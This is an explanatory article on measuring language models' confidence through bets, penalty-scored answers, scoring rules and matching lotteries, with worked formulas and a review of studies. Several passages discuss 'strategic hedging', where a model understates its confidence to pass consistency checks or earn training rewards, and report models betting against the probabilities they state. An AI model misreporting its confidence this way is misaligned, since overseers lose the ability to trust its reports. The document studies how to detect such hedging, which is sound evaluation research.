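# Bets and choices as a measure of how confident a language model is

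## What does it mean to read a model's confidence from its choices?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can report how sure it is of an answer. An experimenter can also offer it a choice whose payoff depends on whether the answer is right, then work out how sure the model would have to be for its choice to make sense. Psychologists and economists have long used such choices to study people's beliefs. Researchers now apply the method to language models, mostly to check whether a model's choices match the confidence it states.

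A model answers a history question and, when asked, says it is "about 50%" sure. It is then offered a bet on the same answer, which it accepts even though it could decline without losing any points. It gains one point if the answer is right and loses four if it is wrong. A model that is 50% sure should expect to lose 1.5 points on average, and it should expect to gain points only if it is more than 80% sure.

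One explanation is that the model was surer than it said. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, leave open the possibility that a model's internal probability fits its decision to answer better than the number it writes down. But the model may equally have answered out of habit, without considering the odds. It may like risk and take a bet that loses on average, as a buyer of lottery tickets does. Or it may not have cared about the points. Experiments on people usually assume that people prefer more money to less. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, find any such assumption hard to justify for a language model, and they doubt that an experimenter can credibly reward one in a simulated task.

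Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask how to interpret a model that gives an event a 60% chance and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which is a good bet for anyone who puts the chance above one in three. The model may have overstated its confidence, or it may be averse to gambling. We can infer a particular confidence from a choice only if we assume something about the chooser's preferences.

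### Stated, log-probability and revealed confidence

*Stated confidence* is the answer a model gives when asked how sure it is, such as a percentage or a phrase from a fixed scale. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had models pick one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range.

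*Log-probability confidence* is based on the probabilities a model uses to produce text. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) rescales the probabilities of the letters A to D to sum to one, then uses the probability of the model's preferred letter as its confidence. The model never writes this number down. The paper also estimates confidence by asking the model the same question repeatedly and measuring how often an answer recurs.

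A model's stated confidence seems to draw on more than the log-probability of its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and found a confidence signal that forms right after the answer, before any request for a rating. This signal explains a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. Stated confidence and token probabilities can therefore disagree without either being a faulty copy of the other.

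*Revealed confidence* is the probability that would make a model's choice sensible, given the payoffs and an assumption about its attitude to risk. It has to be inferred rather than read directly from an output, and the inference is only as reliable as its assumptions. If the model in the opening case is neutral towards risk, its revealed confidence is above 80%. The *signed gap*, revealed confidence minus stated confidence, is then more than 30 percentage points. Both figures are lower bounds, which is all that a single accepted bet can give.

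Smolin and Wilder ask whether one inferred degree of belief per case is enough to predict what a model does across many differently worded questions and decisions. They do not try to settle whether anything inside the model corresponds to that number. On this modest reading, a model "believes" something to degree 80% if treating the model as 80% sure predicts its behaviour well.

A *hedge* is an answer that expresses uncertainty or commits to little, whether or not the uncertainty is real. A model might say "It may have been 1848" when it has no idea of the date or when it is nearly certain of it. Verbal hedges also have to be converted into numbers before they can be compared with anything. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) used other language models to score how decisive a sentence sounds, and checked the scores against the probabilities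 that people associate with each hedging phrase. The correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.68 depending on the scoring model, so the conversion adds considerable noise before the hedges are compared with any bets.

### Calibration and faithfulness

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a model that was overconfident in its stated forecasts. Those it stated at 93% were correct 70% of the time, and those it stated at 75% were correct only 44% of the time. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was better calibrated. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.4 percentage points, against 9.3 for the stated confidence.

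Faithfulness is different from calibration. A model is faithful if it acts on the confidence it states, and testing this doesn't require knowing the right answers. Yamin and colleagues observe that a decision maker can sincerely hold badly calibrated beliefs. A model can also state probabilities that it doesn't use in its decisions, for instance because fine-tuning (the further training that shapes how a model responds) has taught it to state distorted numbers.

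A model can have either property without the other. For example, a model that states 70% confidence on each of a hundred questions and gets seventy right is perfectly calibrated. It should decline the opening bet on every question, because the bet has a positive expected value only above 80% confidence. If it accepts every time, it wins 70 points and loses 120.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports an example of the reverse case. It tested how well Gemma 4 31B's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on factual questions. The measure is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. Stated confidence scored 0.52, but it scored 0.94 at separating the questions the model would answer from those on which it would abstain. These scores measure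 ranking rather than calibration, so the stated numbers could still average out to the model's overall accuracy. On any single question, though, stated confidence gave almost no information about whether the model was right, but a great deal about whether it would answer or abstain.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, examined whether better-calibrated models act more consistently on their confidence. They tested seven models with bets, with the option of a search tool, and with users who disputed the answers. The average rank correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17. Seven models is a small sample, and the individual correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.69, so the average deserves little weight. It is still poor support for certifying a model's conduct by checking its calibration.

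### How a hedge passes a consistency check

Measuring calibration requires knowing the correct answers, and supervisors do not always know them. A forecast about 2028 has no answer yet, and a system that outperforms people at a task will give answers that people cannot grade. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using *consistency checks*, which test whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which one. In tests of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level, its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by up to 69% when the board was only rotated or mirrored.

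Language models also fail such checks, sometimes by a wide margin. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of four mutually exclusive options. These confidences should total 100%, but when the prompt presented the answers as the model's own, the average totals ranged from roughly 198% to 315%.

But a model can pass this test without favoring either side, by giving a claim and its negation 50% each. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, where they tried to extract what a model knows from its internal activations without an answer key. They trained a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to one, and noted that 0.5 for everything satisfies the requirement. So they added a second penalty, the square of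 the smaller of the two probabilities, which is 0.25 when both are 0.5 and zero when one is 1 and the other is 0.

Forcing a system to sound confident makes it commit to answers whether or not it has any knowledge behind them. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that a probe can score perfectly on the combined objective by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, however arbitrary. For example, it could answer "yes" whenever a question has an even number of letters.

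Adding consistency checks makes hedging harder but doesn't rule it out. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list ten rules that a forecaster's probabilities should obey. They point out that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the rules for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. The last of these requires the probability of a claim to equal the average of its probabilities with and without some further fact, weighted by how likely that fact is. This forecaster passes seven of the ten rules in all. It fails, for example, the rule that probabilities must multiply. If one event has a 50% chance, and a second has a 50% chance given the first, then both together should get 25%. A forecaster can pass all ten rules by treating unrelated claims as independent coin tosses and computing every other probability from those, but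 its forecasts are still worthless.

Adding more rules cannot close this gap. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no opponent can assemble a *Dutch book* against it, a combination of bets at those odds that profits whatever happens. Here the model sets the odds and the opponent chooses the bets. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turn the theorem into a test in *Dutch Books for Language Models* and stress that coherent probabilities need not be accurate. A forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150% passes the test. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) states more generally that once a model passes the complete test, no further test of the same answers can show that it is irrational, and that the result does not restrict which beliefs it holds. The test therefore cannot distinguish a sincere "I don't know" from a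 false one.

The checks still have some use. Across fifteen models, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and forecasting accuracy, which suggests that the models they tested did not achieve consistency by giving noncommittal answers. The danger that models will do so grows once developers train them to pass the checks. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for such training, but concede that it can produce overly conservative models that avoid contradiction trivially. They propose rewarding helpfulness and specificity alongside consistency. If a model learns to state less confidence than it has because training rewards this, it is engaging in *strategic hedging*, and a consistency check will score the change as an improvement.

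A choice with consequences penalizes a model for hedging. A model that is fairly sure of a claim but writes "50%" loses nothing on the negation check. If it is then offered the opening bet, it must either turn down points it could expect to win or accept and contradict its own statement. The penalty works only if the payoff matters to the model and the model connects its beliefs to its choices. Andrews notes that a model could have coherent probabilities and rational preferences and still fail to integrate them, so the tests have to look at statements and choices together.

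Researchers use three kinds of test. In a bet, the model is given the odds on an outcome and chooses a side and a stake. In an answer-or-abstain decision, the model chooses whether to bet on its own answer. It receives a reward if it answers correctly, a penalty if it answers incorrectly, and neither if it declines. In a choice between lotteries, the model chooses between winning a prize if its belief is true and winning the same prize with a known probability. The experimenter adjusts that probability until the model is indifferent between the two.

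## How is a probability worked out from a bet?

In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the odds at which they would bet. Ramsey described the strength of a belief as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". However, knowing that a person would buy a bet at some price is not enough to work out their degree of belief. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) gives the example of John, who thinks a politician has a 25% chance of re-election. Patrick offers him a ticket that pays $100 if the politician is re-elected. The ticket is worth $25 to John on average, but he would be happier paying $10, and offering $10 would not mean he thinks the chance is 10%.

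The remedy is to let John name the price and then let Patrick decide who buys and who sells. If John names $10, Patrick can make him the seller, and John collects $10 for a promise he expects to cost him $25. If John names $40, Patrick can make him buy at that price. John is safe as either buyer or seller only at $25, much as a child who cuts a cake and lets a friend pick first is safe only with equal slices. Pawitan and Lee list the game's assumptions. John must have a precise price in mind and give equal weight to winning $100 and losing $100. The sums must also be small relative to his wealth, so that each dollar matters to him as much as the last.

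The American statistician Leonard Savage dropped the assumption about money in 1954. He used preferences between bets to derive both a probability for each event and a *utility* for each outcome, which is a number for how much the chooser values it. Someone who wants $100 and would rather receive it if horse A wins than if horse B wins must think A is more likely to win. How much they value the $100 makes no difference, because the prize is the same in both bets. Pawitan and Lee point out that this works even if the race is already over, as long as the bettor does not know the result. A model is in the same position when it answers a history question.

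Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, gives the general formula. Take a bet that pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise, and write U for the chooser's utility. Then the degree of belief in the claim is

p = (U(bet) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0)).

If the bet's value to the chooser lies two-thirds of the way from nothing to a dollar, the chooser believes the claim to degree 2/3. Elliott does not offer this formula as a definition of belief, and he accepts that it has compelling counterexamples. He argues that it still captures something fundamental, because almost every formal decision theory includes it or something close to it, sometimes with an extra term for attitudes to risk.

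### Is a belief the same thing as a readiness to bet?

In the best-known counterexample, from the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007), a Zen monk looks across a valley at a mountain. He is confident that it is Everest and not K2, but he wants nothing, so he is indifferent between any two bets. In the betting formula, U($1) then equals U($0), and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero, which gives no probability even though the monk has beliefs. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that a degree of belief cannot be defined, even partly, by a link to preferences. On this view, a bet is evidence about a belief, and that evidence is sometimes unavailable.

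Elliott grants that preferences alone do not always settle what someone believes, since two monks with different beliefs and no desires would have exactly the same preferences. But he doubts that many defenders of the betting approach ever thought otherwise. Ramsey held that beliefs combine with desires to cause choices, and he claimed only that a belief's strength could be measured under suitable circumstances. Later writers in this tradition also allowed other evidence. David Lewis, for example, held that a good interpretation of a person should credit them with beliefs that make sense of their actions and fit what they have seen and learned.

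Measuring a language model's confidence depends little on who is right about the nature of belief, because both sides agree that a bet is uninformative when the chooser does not want the prize. A bet for points is therefore uninformative if the model is indifferent to points.

Elliott adds that even a chooser with ordinary desires, unlike the monk, can have preferences that fit more than one set of beliefs. The theorems that recover a single set of probabilities do so by assuming that the chooser has preferences over an enormous range of options. In Savage's version, the chooser must rank every possible way of attaching outcomes to states of the world, including ways that no one could offer. An experimenter who poses a few dozen bets has far less data and must add assumptions about the chooser.

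Offering a bet on a claim can also change how likely the claim is to be true. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that a person's confidence in a claim can differ from their confidence that it would be true if they bet on it. Someone may be fairly sure they will fall asleep by eleven, but much less sure with $1,000 at stake. This is mostly not a problem for questions of settled fact, such as the date of a battle, because a bet can't change the answer. It is more of a problem for bets on whether a model will complete a task, because the bet could affect how hard the model tries.

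### Prices and stakes

The simplest test is a yes-or-no bet. The chooser can give up q points for a ticket that returns one point if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the chooser's confidence in the claim is p, its expected gain from the bet is p − q points. A chooser that cares only about the expected number of points therefore takes the bet when p is greater than q. The opening bet is equivalent to giving up four points for a ticket that returns five, so its threshold is 4/5, or 80%.

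Offering a series of prices narrows the range for p. If a chooser buys at 0.6 and refuses at 0.7, its p is somewhere between them. If the experimenter halves the interval each time, seven questions narrow it to less than a percentage point. But when the chooser is erratic, one stray reply near the start confines the rest of the search to the wrong half. It is safer to offer every price on a fixed grid several times and find the price at which the chooser goes from mostly buying to mostly refusing.

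The inference works only if the chooser is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payoff. A chooser that dislikes risk turns down some bets that are good on average, which makes the bracket too low, while one that enjoys risk accepts some that are bad on average, which makes it too high.

The size of a stake carries more information than a yes or a no. Suppose the chooser can spend any fraction f of a bankroll on tickets at price q, and suppose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Under that assumption every doubling of wealth is worth the same, and losing everything is infinitely bad. With the bankroll set to 1, the chooser ends with 1 − f + f/q if the claim is true and 1 − f if it is false. Expected utility is

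p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best stake, a rule that gamblers know as the Kelly criterion:

f = (p − q) / (1 − q), and therefore p = q + f(1 − q).

A chooser with 90 points stakes 30 of them at a price of 0.25. The stake is a third of the bankroll, so p = 0.25 + (1/3 × 0.75) = 0.5. The chooser buys 120 tickets with the 30 points and ends up with 180 points if the claim is true and 60 if it is false.

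The answer depends heavily on the assumption that utility is the logarithm of wealth. If utility is instead the square root of wealth, the chooser is less cautious, and the same stake of one third implies a p of about 0.37. If utility is minus one divided by wealth, the chooser is more cautious than with the logarithm, and the same stake implies a p of 0.75. A risk-neutral chooser would stake everything at any p above 0.25, so the size of the stake would reveal no more about p than the decision to bet.

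An experimenter can partly check the assumption by changing the price. If the chooser has logarithmic utility, the logarithmic formula gives the same p at every price. The more cautious chooser with p = 0.75 stakes a third of its bankroll at a price of 0.25 and about 27% at a price of 0.5. From those stakes, the formula gives beliefs of 0.50 and 0.63 about the same claim. This mismatch shows that something in the model of the chooser is wrong. The experimenter also has to know what the chooser counts as its bankroll, because a stake of 30 points is a third of a 90-point bankroll but only 3% of a 1,000-point one.

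### Penalties for wrong answers and scores for stated probabilities

An exam with negative marking is also a betting test. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses L points, and an abstention earns nothing. Wang and colleagues work out when answering is worthwhile. A chooser who is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)L from answering, and this is at least zero when

p ≥ L / (1 + L).

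This is the *answer threshold*, the lowest confidence at which answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining. (At exactly that confidence the two are equal.)

| Penalty L | Answer threshold | Expected payoff from answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.909 | −1.2 |
| 100 | 0.990 | −19.2 |

Answering with a penalty of L for being wrong has the same arithmetic as buying a yes-or-no bet on the claim "my answer is right" at a price of L/(1 + L). The penalties therefore determine how tightly the decisions bound the chooser's confidence. Penalties of 1, 10 and 100 cannot distinguish a chooser who is 55% sure from one who is 90% sure, because both answer at the lowest penalty and abstain at the other two. To place a threshold at t, the experimenter sets L = t/(1 − t). Thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 need penalties of 1.5, 2.33, 4 and 9.

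The formula assumes risk neutrality, and it also assumes that abstaining is worth exactly zero to the chooser. The second assumption is doubtful for a model trained to be helpful, which may treat saying nothing as a small failure. If the model treats abstaining as a loss of k points, the threshold falls to (L − k)/(1 + L). With L = 10 and k = 2, it falls from 0.909 to 0.727. An experimenter unaware of this penalty will then read an answer as showing at least 91% confidence when it shows only that confidence is at least 73%. The error inflates revealed confidence, so a model that is merely averse to abstaining can seem to have been understating its confidence.

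A *scoring rule* takes a different approach. The chooser states a probability r and receives a payoff that depends on r and on what turns out to be true, so stated confidence itself becomes the choice. The most widely used is the quadratic rule, according to Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of ways to elicit beliefs. In its simplest form the chooser loses (1 − r)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false. The expected loss for someone with belief p is

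p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The chooser's report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero only when r equals p, so the chooser minimizes the expected loss by honestly reporting p. If p is 0.8, the expected loss is 0.16 for reporting 0.8 and 0.25 for reporting 0.5.

Schlag and colleagues describe a market that produces the same payoffs as the quadratic rule. The price of a ticket rises steadily from zero, and the chooser buys another two-hundredths of a ticket for every hundredth that it rises. A chooser who stops at price r owns 2r tickets and has paid r² for them. A ticket is worth buying as long as its price is below p, so the chooser does best by stopping at p. The quadratic rule is therefore equivalent to a set of yes-or-no bets, one at each price.

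The incentive to report accurately is weak when the report is already close to the model's actual confidence. If a model has p = 0.8, reporting 0.7 raises its expected loss by only 0.01, and a small reward for sounding modest can outweigh that. Suppose training gives the model a bonus of 0.02 for every ten percentage points it takes off its stated confidence. The model then does best by reporting 0.7, so the scoring rule limits this strategic hedging but does not prevent it.

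The quadratic rule is designed to reward honest reports, but it also requires the chooser to be risk-neutral. If the chooser receives one point minus the loss, and its utility is the square root of its points, then its best report when p = 0.8 is about 0.74, because moving towards the middle makes the possible payoffs more equal. A risk-averse chooser therefore does better by hedging, even when it has no other reason to do so.

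### Why the matching lottery was invented

The problem with risk is easiest to see when the experimenter asks for a price. The experimenter describes a ticket that pays 100 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise, and asks what sure amount the chooser would accept in its place. Economists call this amount the *certainty equivalent*. Schlag and colleagues convert it into a probability with the formula p = (r − g)/(y − g), where r is the certainty equivalent, y is what the ticket pays if the claim is true, and g is what it pays if the claim is false.

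Suppose the chooser is 80% confident in the claim and that utility is the square root of money. The ticket's expected utility is 0.8 × √100 = 8. A guaranteed 64 has the same utility, since √64 = 8. The chooser therefore values the ticket at 64, and the formula gives a probability of 0.64. If the chooser had honestly stated 80%, the signed gap would be −16 percentage points, and the chooser would appear to have exaggerated.

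A taste for risk causes the opposite mistake. If utility is the square of money, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000, and its certainty equivalent is √8,000, or about 89. The same honest statement of 80% now has a signed gap of about +9 points. A hedge that understates confidence would produce the same gap, so a single price is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

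A *matching lottery* avoids the problem by replacing the sure amount with a known chance of the same prize. The chooser picks between a bet that pays 100 if the claim is true and a lottery with an n% chance of paying 100, and the experimenter varies n. For the chooser with square-root utility, the bet is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the lottery is worth 10 × n/100, so the two are equal at n = 80. The chooser who squares money compares 8,000 with 10,000 × n/100 and is also indifferent at n = 80. The utility of the prize cancels out of both sides, as long as the chooser wants the prize. This is Savage's comparison of two horses, with a lottery of known chance in place of the second horse.

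*Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) presents the method as a list of 100 questions. In the first, the subject chooses between a bet that pays $20 if an event occurs and a lottery with a 1% chance of paying $20. The lottery's chance rises by one percentage point with each question, up to 100%. Most people will prefer the bet at the top of the list and the lottery at the bottom, and the question at which they switch gives their probability for the event. The experimenter then picks one question at random and pays the subject according to their choice on it.

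The initials stand for Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak, who published the procedure in 1964 to find out what price people put on things. In the version for beliefs, the chooser states a probability r and the experimenter draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If z is no higher than r, the chooser gets the bet; otherwise, the chooser gets a lottery that wins the prize with probability z.

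Misreporting can only hurt. Suppose the chooser believes the claim to degree 0.8 but reports 0.6. If z comes out at 0.7, the chooser gets a 70% lottery and misses a bet that seemed to have an 80% chance of winning. A report of 0.9 goes wrong in the other direction: if z is 0.85, the chooser is left with the bet when an 85% lottery was available. Whenever z falls outside the gap between the report and the belief, the false report makes no difference. Averaged over all values of z, the chance of winning the prize is

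(1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2.

If p = 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an 82% chance of winning, and reporting 0.5 gives 77.5%. Misreporting lowers the chance of winning by half the extra loss it would bring under the quadratic rule. Anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of it, whatever their attitude to risk. But the incentive to report truthfully is weak, and a model with something to gain from hedging might well give up 4.5 percentage points to do so.

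According to *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, the economist Edi Karni's 2009 analysis of this method makes only two assumptions about the chooser. The chooser must act as if the event has some definite probability, and must prefer a higher chance of the larger reward to a lower one. Neither assumption restricts the shape of the chooser's utility function.

Healy gives *monotonicity* as the condition for all such lists, meaning that a subject never prefers a random payment that is worse than another in some outcomes and better in none. However, the procedure is itself a lottery over lotteries, because a random draw selects the row and the row may then pay out a lottery. If the subject multiplies the probabilities of the two stages and considers only the overall chance of each prize, monotonicity implies that they maximise expected utility. An experimenter who thinks that the subject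 does this multiplication but does not maximise expected utility therefore has no reason to trust the answers.

The layout of the questions can matter too. Healy reports that Holt and Smith (2016) got more accurate answers from a list than from a description in terms of a randomly drawn number. Brown and Healy (2018) found that people answered truthfully when each row had its own screen and the order was random, but not when all the rows appeared on one screen. Healy still recommends the list for human subjects, because asking every row separately takes too long. Time is much less of an obstacle with a language model, since the experimenter can put each row in a fresh conversation.

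The utilities cancel only if the chooser doesn't care how the prize is won. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reports an experiment in which people's desire for control, one such concern, distorted matching probabilities by a sizable amount. For example, suppose that winning by being right is worth 10% more to a chooser than winning the same prize by luck. A belief of 0.8 then matches a lottery with an 88% chance of winning, and the signed gap is +8 points even though the chooser hasn't hedged. Language models could plausibly have a preference of this kind, because developers train them to give right answers.

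All of these payments also require someone to find out whether the claim is true. Healy knows of no way to give people a strict incentive for honesty about events that nobody can observe and verify before the experiment ends, and suspects that none exists. This limits how far bets can make up for the weakness of consistency checks. An experimenter can still offer a model a bet on a question that nobody can yet settle, but the choice is informative about the model's confidence only if the model behaves as though someone will settle the bet.

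### When does asking about confidence change the choice?

If an experimenter rewards both a choice and a statement of confidence in it, the reward for the statement can lead the subject to choose an option they think is worse. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) describes a subject who is unsure of the right answer to a multiple-choice question but knows that one option is wrong. The subject may earn more by picking that option and correctly reporting that it has almost no chance of being right.

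Scoring both the answer and the stated confidence can reward a subject for deliberately answering wrongly. For example, a subject might give a question's four options probabilities of 40%, 30%, 30% and zero. A right answer earns one point. The subject then states its confidence in the chosen answer and earns K points minus K times the quadratic loss. Choosing the most likely option and reporting 0.4 earns 0.4 + 0.76K points on average, while choosing the option with zero probability and reporting zero earns K. The deliberately wrong answer therefore earns more once K is above 1.67. Awarding the quadratic score as chances of winning a prize, a common way to deal with risk aversion, doesn't remove this problem, because honest reports near 0 or 1 still earn more on average than honest reports near the middle.

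A matching lottery removes the temptation. Suppose the subject reports truthfully a belief p that the chosen answer is right, and the prize is worth R. The expected payment from the lottery stage is

R(p² + (1 − p²)/2) = (R/2)(1 + p²).

The p² term comes from draws in which the subject gets the bet, and the rest comes from draws in which the subject gets the lottery. The expected payment rises as p goes from zero to one. It is 0.5R for an option with no chance of being right and 0.58R for the 40% option, so the best answer to the original question is also the best one for the confidence question. An experimenter can therefore truthfully tell the subject that the best strategy is to choose the likeliest answer and then report an honest probability.

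Pęski and Stewart prove a general condition for this, which they call *alignment*. Write u(a, θ) for the payoff from choosing a when the truth is θ, and suppose the experimenter asks for the subject's expectation of some quantity X(a, θ). The question is aligned if X has the form

X(a, θ) = u(a, θ) + d(θ),

where d depends on the truth and not on the choice. Rescaling X, or adding a constant to it, makes no difference, even if the adjustment varies with the choice. Because d is the same whatever the subject does, the choice that maximises the expected value of X is also the choice that maximises the expected payoff. "How likely is it that your answer is right?" passes when every right answer earns the same reward and every wrong one earns nothing, because the probability of being right is then just the expected payoff divided by the reward.

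Alignment is always enough to make honest elicitation possible. Pęski and Stewart show that it is also necessary in one large class of problems. These problems have at least four options, any two of which can tie for best, and payoffs that vary independently enough across the options. Giving partial credit for near misses can break alignment, because the answer most likely to be exactly right may then differ from the answer with the highest expected score. In that case, no payment scheme can elicit the probability of being exactly right without affecting which answer is chosen.

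Questions about a whole test can fail as well. Pęski and Stewart imagine a test that asks the same four-option question four times. The experimenter then asks how likely the subject is to have scored at least one point. A subject who gives a different answer each time is guaranteed exactly one point and can report 100%, but the best way to maximise the score is to give the likeliest answer all four times. Asking for the expected score avoids this conflict. So does asking for *expected regret*, the amount by which the subject expects to fall short of the best possible choice. The question about expected regret is aligned in every decision problem.

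The condition also has a practical use in answer-or-abstain experiments, where the natural design asks for confidence only when the model has answered. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses ten, abstaining scores zero, and the model is 60% sure. Answering has an expected payoff of −3.4 points, so the model should abstain. If answering also gives it a matching lottery for a prize worth R, it expects a further 0.68R, and any prize above five points makes answering worthwhile. One way to restore alignment is to give a model that abstains a matching lottery too, with the bet on its answer replaced by a known chance equal to the answer threshold, 0.909. This lottery is worth about 0.91R, more than the model can expect from the lottery after answering unless its confidence is above the threshold. The reward for stating confidence then favours answering in exactly the cases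 where the original scoring does.

These results are about incentives. Pęski and Stewart assume that a random draw decides whether the subject's payment depends on the choice or the report. Paying for both would let a cautious subject use one to insure against the other. Asking for a report can also affect the choice for reasons other than payment. They cite an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox (2009) in which rewarding people for stating their beliefs changed how they played a repeated game, perhaps because it made them think differently about the game.

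A language model's earlier answers can also affect its later ones, because everything it writes becomes part of the text from which it produces its next answer. A model that has just written "50%" may refuse a bet because refusing fits with what it wrote, even if it would have accepted the bet a moment earlier. Asking for the confidence and offering the bet in the same conversation can therefore make the model's statements and choices agree more than they otherwise would. Experimenters can avoid this by using separate conversations, provided that both refer to the same answer.

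## Do models bet in line with the confidence they state?

Pal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of bets with stated confidence, and found that models often bet against the probabilities they had given. They tested three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and four commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), all from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

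The experimenters measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model to write a probability, called its stated confidence. They also asked it to reply with T or F and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two letters, called its log-probability confidence. For some tests, they drew 100 answers to the same question and counted how many matched the model's default answer. The betting test used only the first two measures.

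### Bets at market prices

Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could do the arithmetic. Each model had $100 to bet on whether a fair coin would land heads, at a market price that implied a 25% or a 75% chance. They told the model to maximise either a linear utility, under which only the average payoff matters, or a logarithmic one. At a price of 25%, the best bet on heads is the whole $100 under linear utility and $33.33 under logarithmic utility, by the stake formula given earlier. They recorded how many dollars each bet was from the best one, giving bets on heads and tails opposite signs, so a bet could be as much as $200 off.

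GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best bet every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral did so under linear utility, but their bets were off by $8 to $21 under logarithmic utility. Llama always chose the right side, but its bets were off by $33 to $50. Gemma chose the wrong side in two of its four bets.

The logarithmic prompt also contains an error. In one worked example, a trader thinks an event has a 15% chance, while the market price implies 25%. The example gives the correct bet as $13.30 on No, but the Kelly criterion gives $40. The three best models still sized their own bets correctly, so they were evidently not just copying the example.

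The main test used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website for forecasting public events, all opened after the models' training data ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The market price implied a 45.4% chance. The models first gave their confidence without seeing a price. They then got a betting prompt that included the price, and had to give a new estimate and bet up to $100. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best bet for the confidence the model had first given.

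The experimenters also calculated how far two simple strategies, never betting and betting as if every event had a 50% chance, would fall from the best bet. Suppose a model says 55.4% on the revenue question. Under logarithmic utility, its best bet is $18.30 on Yes. Not betting is $18.30 away from that. Betting as if the chance were 50% means putting $8.40 on Yes, which is $9.90 away. A model that bets $18.30 on No is $36.60 away. Under logarithmic utility, most of the models were further from their best bets on average than both simple strategies, whether the experimenters used written probabilities or log-probabilities.

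That comparison is a little harsh, because the prompt did not allow the models to decline. Sizing a bet is also difficult, as the coin toss showed for the smaller models. A simpler test is whether a model bets on the right side, which is Yes if its confidence is above the price and No if it is below. No model did so more than 79% of the time under any combination of utility and confidence measure, and the GPT models chose the wrong side in most cases.

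A model that bets on the wrong side may have either understated or overstated its confidence. If it says 40% and backs Yes at a price of 45%, its revealed confidence is at least 45% and the signed gap is positive. If it says 80% and backs No at a price of 60%, its revealed confidence is at most 60% and the gap is negative. The mismatch rate counts both as errors, but only understatement could be a sign of hedging.

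### Could the market price explain the mismatch?

One objection is that comparing a model's bet with its earlier stated belief is unfair, because the model saw the price only when it bet. Each Metaculus question in the test had at least 100 forecasters, so a model might reasonably update its belief based on their combined view, and its bet would then reflect the new belief.

Suppose a model says 80% and then sees a price of 40%. If it moves halfway towards the price, its new belief is 60%. More generally, if the model's first belief is p, the price is q, and the model keeps a share w of its disagreement with the price, its new belief is

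p′ = q + w(p − q).

If the model moves only part of the way toward the price (w above zero), p′ is on the same side of q as p was. Under logarithmic utility the best stake shrinks in proportion to w, here from $66.67 to $33.33, but the model should still bet on Yes. Learning from the price can therefore explain some of the errors in bet size, but not bets on the opposite side.

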